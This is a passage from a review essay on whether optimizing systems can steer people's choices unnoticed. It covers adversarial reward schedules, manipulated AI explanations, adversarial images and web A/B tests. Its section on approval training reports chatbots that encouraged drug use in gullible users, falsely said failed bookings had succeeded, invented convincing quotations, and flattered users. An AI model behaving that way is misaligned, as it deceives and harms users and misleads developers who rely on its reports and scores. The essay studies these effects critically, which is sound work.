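| 4 | 75% | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 5 | 70% | Both | Left | Smiley face |
| 6 | 80% | Neither | Right | Sad face |

The program has now placed three rewards on each square, as the rules require. But the person has picked the left square five times and won three times, and has picked the right square once and lost, so left looks much better.

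The adversary used further tactics in simulated games. Once a simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded only some of the target picks, which saved rewards for later without changing the player's choices much. When the player strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded target picks more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square, find no reward and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

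A participant steered in this way was behaving sensibly. If asked why they preferred the left square, they could have truthfully said that, from what they had seen, it rewarded them more often. They could not have known that a program was predicting their picks and hiding the other rewards. The influence went unrecognized because the rules of the game made those rewards impossible to see, not because of any weakness in human perception or self-knowledge. Anyone with the program's log could have found the hidden rewards immediately. A shopping site or a news feed has a similar power, since it decides which items its users never see.

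Dezfouli and colleagues do not report asking participants what they had noticed, in this game or in the two others they tried.

### Errors and misplaced trust

The second game tested self-control. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and had to avoid pressing it when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials, and the adversary could choose only which ones. It received no information about how the person was doing, so it had to find an order that would cause people in general to make mistakes.

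The imitation was built from data on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They made more mistakes on the rare shape late in the task, and the adversary moved more of the rare shapes there. It still spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have kept people alert. The 139 people who got the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order. That is almost a quarter more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The two groups also seem to have done the task at different times, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

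The third game was about trust and lasted ten rounds. In each round the participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest some of them with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to pay back. The adversary played the partner. It had trained against a model that imitated 232 earlier players, whose partner had repaid random amounts.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of their program to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, even on small investments, then sharply reduced its repayments once people were investing more. In the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the partner that repaid at random. Nobody had programmed in this strategy, which swindlers have long used. Participants could see this happening, at least by the end, because the game showed them every repayment.

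They trained another version to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. If someone invested 10 units, for example, which became 30, the partner typically returned about 30% of that, leaving each player with roughly 20. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either of the other partners. The same method can therefore push people toward a fair or unfair result, depending on which one its makers reward.

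### The choice engineering competition

The 484 records used for the first imitation came from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which had turned the two-option game into a contest between researchers. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Each entry was a reward schedule, a plan for which of a person's choices are rewarded and when. The contest kept the same rules, with 100 picks in total and 25 rewards assigned to each option.

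The contest had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance, so every participant faced the same one. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each person's picks. There are about 6 × 10^46 possible static schedules, too many to test on people, so entrants needed either a model to search with or an idea of what would work.

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, and gave more participants to the entries that were doing well. Two accounts of the result then appeared in May 2025, and they seem to contradict each other:

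- Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release, says the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several known tendencies in how people choose, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices.
- Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, analyzed the data from both tracks and found that their own program, RaCaS, had beaten every other entry. They had built it on a psychological idea, not a mathematical model.

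The two entries probably won different tracks. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and its average of 69.8% was the highest in either track. CATIE almost certainly won the static track. The press release does not mention that there were two tracks. The organizers' results paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that the model-based approach was the most successful, which fits the static track but not the dynamic one.

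Even in the static track, the model's lead over intuition was small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's developers, says that the team also entered static schedules based on intuition, which put most of the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others. The best of these scored about 64%, not significantly different from the winning model's score. Comparisons reported by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues imply that the winner scored about 65%, roughly one percentage point higher. Hebrew University says that CATIE significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition alone, which may be true of those schedules as a group but apparently not of the best one.

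### How a regular pattern held people's choices

RaCaS's developers, then PhD students, got the idea from watching colleagues play. The colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic, and the developers wondered whether the feeling of understanding a pattern might itself keep people on one side.

RaCaS therefore rewarded picks of the target side in a regular rhythm. At first every second pick of the target won, then every third, every fourth and, in the middle of the game, every fifth, after which the intervals became shorter again. If someone tried the other side, the rhythm stopped until they returned. The program mostly placed the other side's rewards at the same moments as target rewards, when a person following the rhythm would be picking the target. It left the rest of the other side's rewards until the end.

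The 262 people who played against RaCaS picked the target about twice as often as the other side. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16, meaning that the average shift away from 50% was 1.16 times the spread between individuals. People picked the target 70.4% of the time with one version of the program and 69.2% with a slightly different one, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

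The pattern cost people a little money. Participants who divided their picks fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference worth less than four cents.

Regularity may not have caused the preference. RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards, as Dezfouli's adversary did, so people really did get rewards more often when they chose the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the appeal of a pattern from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. Doing so would require comparing regular and irregular schedules that hide the other side's rewards equally well.

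Nobody measured awareness in this experiment either. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that future studies ask participants to reproduce the pattern. Many could probably do so, because the program was designed to give them a pattern they could follow. But they may not have realized that the program was keeping them away from the other side.

RaCaS and the trained adversary both moved people to about 70%, in nearly identical games. Nobody has tested them side by side, but a search with no psychological theory seems to have done about as well as a method designed by two students. This strongly supports the claim that an optimizer can find a channel of influence on its own. But it does not suggest that a search finds forms of influence that people would never think of, because the students also came up with the adversary's main tactic, hiding the other side's rewards.

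### Explanations altered to change decisions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied a similar method to decisions that look more like real work. Each participant judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact or word had counted for or against the recommendation. For example, a university degree might count toward a high income and short working hours against it.

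The researchers collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then searched for explanations that would make the network predict the decision they wanted. They did not change the AI's recommendation, and the numbers in the explanation still had to add up in favor of it. But the search began from random numbers, so the explanation did not have to reflect how the AI had reached its recommendation.

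In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions discriminatory. For instance, they pushed participants to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They compared these participants with people who saw standard explanations, and measured the gaps between demographic groups in false positives and false negatives.

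The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in wrong yes answers for the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in wrong no answers for the biased texts. The evidence was weaker for toxic texts. Li and Yin found a clear effect on three of eight measures, which is more than chance would normally produce but a narrower result than their statement that people are "easily influenced" suggests.

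They also tried a helpful version, which steered people toward the answer that a combination of human and AI judgment favored. It made people's decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was the task involving toxic texts, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything wrong, but they don't report how many noticed. Their survey asked participants to rate the explanations for qualities such as transparency, usefulness and trust, and the ratings did not differ significantly between altered and standard explanations. With about 80 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.45, so it could have missed a moderate drop in ratings. Someone can also find an explanation odd and still rate it as fairly useful, especially if they have never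 seen a normal one.

Participants rated explanations that began as random numbers about as transparent and useful as explanations derived from the AI. This suggests that participants could not judge the quality of either kind, so the altered explanations would not have needed to be disguised.

### Pictures altered to shift what people see

Programs have also searched for changes to pictures. Tiny changes to many pixels can make an image-recognition neural network label a panda as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. A program finds these changes by calculating, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the network's confidence in the wrong label. It shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises that confidence, then repeats the process, keeping the changes within a fixed limit.

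Nobody can make this calculation for a human brain, so researchers use networks as simulated viewers and test whether pictures that affect the networks also affect people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten image-recognition networks at once, each with an added blurring step that imitates the eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. People could notice a change that large, but the researchers allowed it to make the pictures more likely to affect people as well as networks. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

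People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same alteration upside down. A later analysis of what appear to be the same 38 people found an increase of between 4 and 9 percentage points. In another test, people saw an airplane altered toward "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog", both of which were wrong. They picked the targeted label more than half the time, which shows that the alterations did more than blur the picture.

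People were generally not fooled when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues did not measure what participants noticed during the experiment, but they had made the changes large enough to see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked. In the most convincing experiment, the program had altered one version toward "cat", for example, and the other toward "truck". Participants had to say which version looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others, even if the picture showed an omelet. Their answers changed with the question, which a general preference for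 the clearer or less distorted picture would not explain.

At a change of 2 levels, people chose the program's predicted version 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that had played no part in making the pictures selected that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was about d = 0.2, measured against chance as for RaCaS. It grew with larger changes, but people still rarely mislabeled the pictures when asked what they showed.

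These results come closest to an influence that a program finds and people cannot report. But Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask participants whether they could see the alterations, or whether they felt they were guessing. In a control experiment, pictures altered toward the target looked more distorted than the control pictures, so some of the changes were probably visible. A better test would be to ask people which picture the program had altered, or to have them bet on their answers, as Peters and Lau did with faint stripes.

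Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found the largest effects, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used networks trained on altered pictures to make them harder to fool, which also makes their responses more like people's. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a masking image, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. With the strongest alterations in the main tests, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the program altered pictures to steer people toward a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

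A simpler method, blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same limit on the total change, had no effect on people's answers. Alterations made with an ordinary network did not push people toward the target either. So the search found effective alterations that the simpler method missed, but only when the simulated viewer was similar enough to a human one.

The limits on these pictures are harder to compare because Gaziv and colleagues restricted the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel. Their limit was 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of that size, spread evenly, would shift every pixel by about 20 brightness levels. The 2-level changes in the previous study could reach only about 3 on the same scale, a tenth as much.

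Gaziv and colleagues did not measure awareness either. A viewer who sees only the altered picture cannot know that it started as a dog. But the program had drawn recognizable features of the new animal into the picture, and someone who sees those features and answers "bird" is reporting what is on the screen. The large shift came from changes people could probably see, while the changes most likely to go unseen moved answers by two percentage points.

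That figure may rise as models of human vision improve. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to choose between pictures altered by two types of network, and people found those from one type more convincing about 60% of the time. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses altered images to change the activity of groups of neurons. Changing neural activity does not necessarily change a person's choices, though, and the person might well notice the altered image.

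The small effects also depend on how researchers ask the question. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people agree only weakly with networks about such pictures, and that the agreement depends on which pictures and answers the experimenters choose. A network classified one picture, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. People offered "volcano" among unrelated answers might well choose it, so the researchers offered alternatives that also resembled the curve, such as a table lamp. People don't have to make forced choices like these outside a laboratory, such as deciding which of two omelets looks more like a cat.

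### Narrow tasks and low stakes

All of these experiments used artificial tasks in which participants had little to lose. In the game with two squares, people had no reason to prefer either side and could win or lose only a few cents. Creating a preference where none exists is much easier than reversing one that someone cares about. The exceptions in Li and Yin's results are consistent with this, because both the harmful and the helpful explanations had the least effect on the toxic text task, which people could already do well.

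The games also gave the programs unusually good conditions. Participants made the same choice 100 times in a few minutes and got an immediate result each time, with nothing else competing for their attention. A person using a phone might make a comparable choice once a day, for reasons that don't appear in the software's data. An imitation trained on such records would probably be less accurate, and Dezfouli's mismatched adversaries show how quickly the effect shrinks when the imitation is wrong.

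In other ways the games were harder for a program than real life would be. The adversary had to give both squares equal rewards, but a company can offer a discount on the product it wants to sell. The adversary also had only one short session with each person, while a popular app may have years of records. And many choices people make online are trivial, such as which video to watch next, so an influence that works only when people are almost indifferent could still affect many of them.

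The low stakes are a more serious problem for any conclusion about awareness. Someone who can lose only four cents has little reason to wonder whether the game is rigged, but might become suspicious much sooner with a month's wages at risk. Most of these experiments would not have detected suspicion anyway, because the researchers recorded what people chose and not what they suspected.

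## What language models learn when trained on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, so approval is another kind of behavioral feedback. A chatbot has far more freedom in choosing its words than a program has in placing rewards or adjusting pixels. In principle, it could therefore learn ways to win approval that no researcher would think to test.

### From ratings to training

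Developers usually train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers then build a reward model from these choices and use it to train the language model, as Meta did with clicks on ads.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Only the score affects the training. A rater who slightly favors long answers may sincerely say that length doesn't matter, but the training data records only the rater's choices, so the model learns to write longer answers.

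Training can also magnify a weak preference. If people prefer one kind of answer to another 52.4% of the time, or 1.1 to 1, the standard formula gives it a score about 0.1 higher. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, if the two answers were equally likely at first, the preferred one becomes e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the other, where β is the strength of the penalty. That is 2.7 times as likely if β is 0.1, and 148 times if β is 0.02.

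In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of scientific abstracts. Only one version had been trained on human preferences. That version used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one of which had many of the words that the preference-trained version favored. People chose that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

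Raters could hardly notice such a weak preference in their own choices, so the model may have been trained on an influence they did not recognize. The evidence is indirect, because the two versions of Llama also differed in other ways and the raters only said which abstract they preferred, not why. Readers soon noticed the resulting overuse of words like "delve" by chatbots, and newer models overuse them less. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, since updated) reports that GPT-5 uses "delve" less often than human authors do.

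### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings come from the users themselves. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and trained it further in four kinds of conversation:

- Therapy. A user talks about a problem, such as the temptation to take drugs, and wants encouragement to give in.
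- Booking. A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- Advice. A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Politics. A user asks a question that reveals their opinion.

All the users were simulated. Another AI model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of the users. It also rated the answers, except in the advice conversations, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings because Llama's were not realistic enough. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the best-rated as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both.

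Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft, and agreed with extreme political views. When advising undecided users, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice. After a failed booking, it said the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

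At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having 98% of users rate harmful encouragement poorly. The other 2% still rewarded it, and their background descriptions implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

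This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original chatbot.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully from the training data. This often helped, but when bookings failed, the chatbot stopped claiming that they had succeeded and instead talked users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The result fits the argument that penalties make influence harder to see, although users could still read the discouragement. They could not see the failed booking behind it, much as players could not see the rewards that Dezfouli's adversary had hidden.

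Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on those scores.

The main limitation is that the researchers built the weaknesses into the simulation. They decided which users would reward bad answers, and in the advice conversations they had users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, which they admit is unrealistic. So the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find a weakness and exploit it selectively, but it doesn't show how many real people have such weaknesses. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough. That seems right for flattery, since some people surely reward a chatbot for telling them what they want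 to hear.

### Real evaluators and a disputed result

Wen and colleagues tested real people on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

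For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because they had found that students relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
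|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin flip. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't being lazy. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, contradicted itself less, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

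Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated users, so he was not opposed to the general idea. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the passages, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them.

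Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The shortened passages alone therefore do not explain the earlier trade-off between reward and accuracy. The researchers did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

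Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They said that such cuts are common in practice and that they withheld the passages to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long sources.

The measurements of human error remain valid, because real evaluators did approve more wrong answers. But they support only the claim that a model learns to be convincing when its training cannot reward it for being right, which is narrower than the claim in the original paper's title. That could still happen whenever raters judge something they cannot check.

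### Flattery and farewells in deployed chatbots

OpenAI ran into a related problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It updated the model in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

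The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of training on user ratings.

It does show how approval can hide a problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. The flattery was visible all along, but OpenAI had no specific test for it and released the update because the other results were good. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong.

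*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained two versions of the chatbot on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a small weight in one version and a larger weight in the other. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one.

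The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. With the larger weight, it also said "bye" in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes tried to end a conversation that the user had just started. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The model had learned to use a word that went along with satisfaction but did not necessarily cause it. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

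The researchers found these changes by reading examples and running a program that rates how positive a text is. They acknowledge that these methods could miss subtler changes. They thought the cheerful tone contributed to the extra hearts but did not measure how much, so something less obvious could also have had an effect.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Presentation affects which answers people vote for in ordinary comparisons. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the order of the models changed when the organization adjusted the rankings for the length and formatting of answers. Arena describes length as the dominant style factor and formatting as secondary.

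Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 127,000 votes from a similar site run by the French government. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding constant the others and the model that wrote the answer. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, a difference of one standard deviation in a feature had these effects:

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning, from 50% |
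|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

These preferences are not necessarily mistakes. A longer answer may be more complete, and a model that reasons well may organize its answers well. Correcting the rankings for formatting made them match independent tests of ability slightly less well on all seven tests that Zilinskas and colleagues used, although each difference could have been due to chance. If formatting only misled voters, the correction should have improved the match.

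Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) came closer to isolating the cause by rewriting answers to change mainly one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They then asked people and reward models to choose between the two versions. On average, the features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made a strong reward model more likely to choose it (+0.36). In the data used to train such models, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned rules from patterns like this that people do not follow. Some of the padding and jargon in chatbots' answers may therefore have no effect on people.

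The preference for length also depends on the task. Raters in *SocialArena* (2026) compared short role-playing answers using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. They chose the longer answer only 51.05% of the time. But the answers typically differed in length by just three tokens, or pieces of words, so a preference for length would have had little effect.

Researchers have done less to measure the effect of confident tone. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosking and colleagues in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive. In the reading task that Wen's team ran, evaluators were more often completely sure that a wrong answer was right after the model had been trained. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. These findings suggest that people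 rate smooth, assured answers somewhat higher than they deserve, but none of them isolates tone as well as the French votes isolate bold text.

It is less clear whether raters know that presentation sways them. *compar:IA* (2026) says that some voters on the French site may rely on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. These voters might readily admit it. Voters can also give "clear formatting" as a reason, but the released data does not link reasons to votes, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Bold text mattered much less in conversations with several exchanges, where it raised the odds of winning by 3.1% instead of 15.8%. People may rely on bold text less once they have read more, though those who continue a conversation probably differ from those who stop after one answer.

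*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiments to this kind of rating. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person praised the substituted answer, which contained factual errors, as "specific and accurate". As with the photographs and jams, this result is a good reason to distrust people's explanations, but it does not show that bold text or length swayed them without their knowledge.

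### What these searches could have found

Training language models on human approval has mostly produced flattery, false confidence and attractive presentation, all of which readers can notice if they look. This may be because these are what win people's approval, or because the experiments could not have found much else.

The simulated users are a serious limitation. A language model playing a person can reproduce weaknesses that people have written about, such as a liking for praise, but there is little reason to expect it to share weaknesses that nobody has discovered. It may also exaggerate the familiar ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose the more flattering of two answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so only about half the time. The flattery that emerged in Williams and colleagues' experiments is therefore weak evidence of how much flattery influences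 real people, and the absence of less familiar kinds of influence is hardly evidence that real people aren't susceptible to them.

The language models also limit the search. Training strengthens what a model already says occasionally, such as flattery and false reassurance, which are common in human writing. An odd arrangement of words that sways people would have to turn up by chance many times before ratings could reinforce it. The small models in these experiments were also much weaker than the chatbots of late 2026, which can write in more varied ways.

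But the results from real users are similar. Ratings from ChatGPT's users probably contributed to flattery, and hearts from Meta's users produced cheerfulness and farewells. The real users' feedback was independent of the simulations, so flattery is unlikely to be just a product of the simulations. The most likely explanation is that pleasing people openly is an easy way to win their approval, and models learn the easy ways first during training.

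Han and colleagues made sure that their reward model did not favor long answers, and the chatbot's answers stayed about the same length while its tone changed. If they had also held cheerfulness and farewells constant, any remaining rise in hearts would have had to come from something they had not yet noticed, and what that would be is an open question.

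## Large experiments on live websites and social media feeds

Experiments on large websites can detect effects far too small to detect in a laboratory. A test that divides 32 million users evenly between two versions of a page has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.001. For the study of self-help tapes, the effect would have to be about d = 0.37 to have the same chance of being detected. The users are also doing something they chose to do, with no experimenter present to give them hints. But a live test usually records only what people do, so it lacks data on what they notice.

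### Small changes in color

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, describe tests from Microsoft, Amazon and LinkedIn. In 2013, Microsoft tested new font colors on its search engine, Bing. The winning version changed three colors so slightly that Kohavi and colleagues ask readers whether they can tell the difference in the paper's illustration. Users completed their tasks more often and faster, and revenue rose by over $10 million a year. The gain seemed suspiciously large, so Microsoft repeated the test with 32 million users and got the same result.

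In another test, with over 10 million users, a different background color for advertisements cut revenue by 12%, or more than $150 million a year. That implies annual revenue of roughly $1.25 billion, of which the font colors were worth a little under 1%.

The people who stopped clicking on ads clicked on other parts of the page instead, and the share who clicked on nothing did not measurably change. Kohavi and colleagues repeatedly found that design changes easily move clicks from one part of a page to another but rarely affect whether people click at all.

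Nobody reports asking these users what they noticed. Each user saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with, so it is very unlikely that many could have named the colors as a reason for their clicks. That would make this unrecognized influence, although the font colors may simply have made the page easier to read. The ad background is more ambiguous because its color helps people tell ads from ordinary results, and a color could earn more by making ads harder to recognize.

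A change can still affect people's behavior after they notice it. When Microsoft's MSN site began opening its Hotmail link in a new tab, people who used the link clicked 8.9% more on the home page. On the day all users got the change, a fifth of feedback messages were about it, and most of those were negative. The complaints faded within weeks, but the extra clicks continued.

### Delays of a fraction of a second

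Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reported what happened when Google deliberately slowed its results for some users:

| Added delay | Point in loading the page | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | Before anything loads | 4 weeks | None detected |
| 100 milliseconds | Before anything loads | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 milliseconds | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
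| 200 milliseconds | After the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 milliseconds | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

A drop of 0.59% is about one search in every 170, which no user could plausibly notice in their own behavior. The drop grew with time, from 0.44% in the first three weeks of the longest delay to 0.74% in the last three. After Google removed the delay, the same users still searched 0.21% less than others over the next five weeks, presumably because they had gotten used to searching slightly less.

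Bing ran a similar test for two weeks and found that every 100 milliseconds of delay reduced revenue by about 0.6%. Kohavi and colleagues also cite a 1% loss of sales at Amazon for the same delay. They attribute this figure to Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer, but give no details of the test.

The effect of a delay depends on which part of the page is delayed. Bing delayed only the right-hand pane by 250 milliseconds in a test with almost 20 million users and found no effect on its main measures.

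### Whether people noticed the delays

*New Google study on speed in search* (Linden, 2009) called Google's delays difficult for users to perceive. *For Impatient Web Users, an Eye Blink Is Just Too Long* (Lohr, 2012) quotes a Google engineer who said that people "subconsciously" dislike waiting. Neither source cites a test of what users perceived, but researchers have studied this separately in laboratories.

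In *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone had 40 people use two imitation search engines, one yellow and one blue. One always took a quarter of a second to return results, and the other took between two and five seconds, depending on the participant. After 60 searches on each, participants chose which engine to use for each of ten more searches, then said which had been faster. The most common answer was that there was no difference. Only the group with the five-second delay clearly tended to identify the faster engine.

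People with a delay of two or three seconds still chose the faster engine somewhat more often, which may be weak evidence of influence without awareness. The result was barely statistically significant, and these participants' answers about speed may have been too noisy to reveal a weak impression. They may also have noticed the waiting without connecting it to a color, since the experiment mixed searches on the two engines.

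In *Unconscious Physiological Effects of Search Latency on Users and Their Click Behaviour* (2015), Barreda-Ángeles, Arapakis and colleagues added delays of 500, 750 or 1,000 milliseconds to the searches of 19 people while recording the sweat response in their fingers and the activity of a muscle used in frowning. Both were stronger with the delays, but participants' ratings of their mood, their concentration and the search engine did not change significantly.

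This is weak evidence that the reactions were unconscious. With 19 people, the questionnaires could have missed a moderate effect, and they included no questions about the delays. The frowning was also strongest at 750 milliseconds rather than 1,000, which is odd if it reflects annoyance at waiting.

Barreda-Ángeles and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people usually missed added delays under 500 milliseconds but were very likely to notice delays above 1,000 milliseconds. Most of Google's users therefore probably did not notice the delays that made them search less. Nobody has confirmed this by measuring both awareness and behavior in the same people at delays that short.

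### How companies select and explain their results

The published cases are a small and unusual selection. Bing ran thousands of tests a year, and most failed. Those that succeeded typically improved the main measures by 0.1% to 1%, and perhaps one test in 500 produced a large, repeatable gain for little work. Because breakthroughs are so rare, Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a single result that just reaches statistical significance has only about a 3% chance of being a real one. They therefore repeated their surprising results before publishing them.

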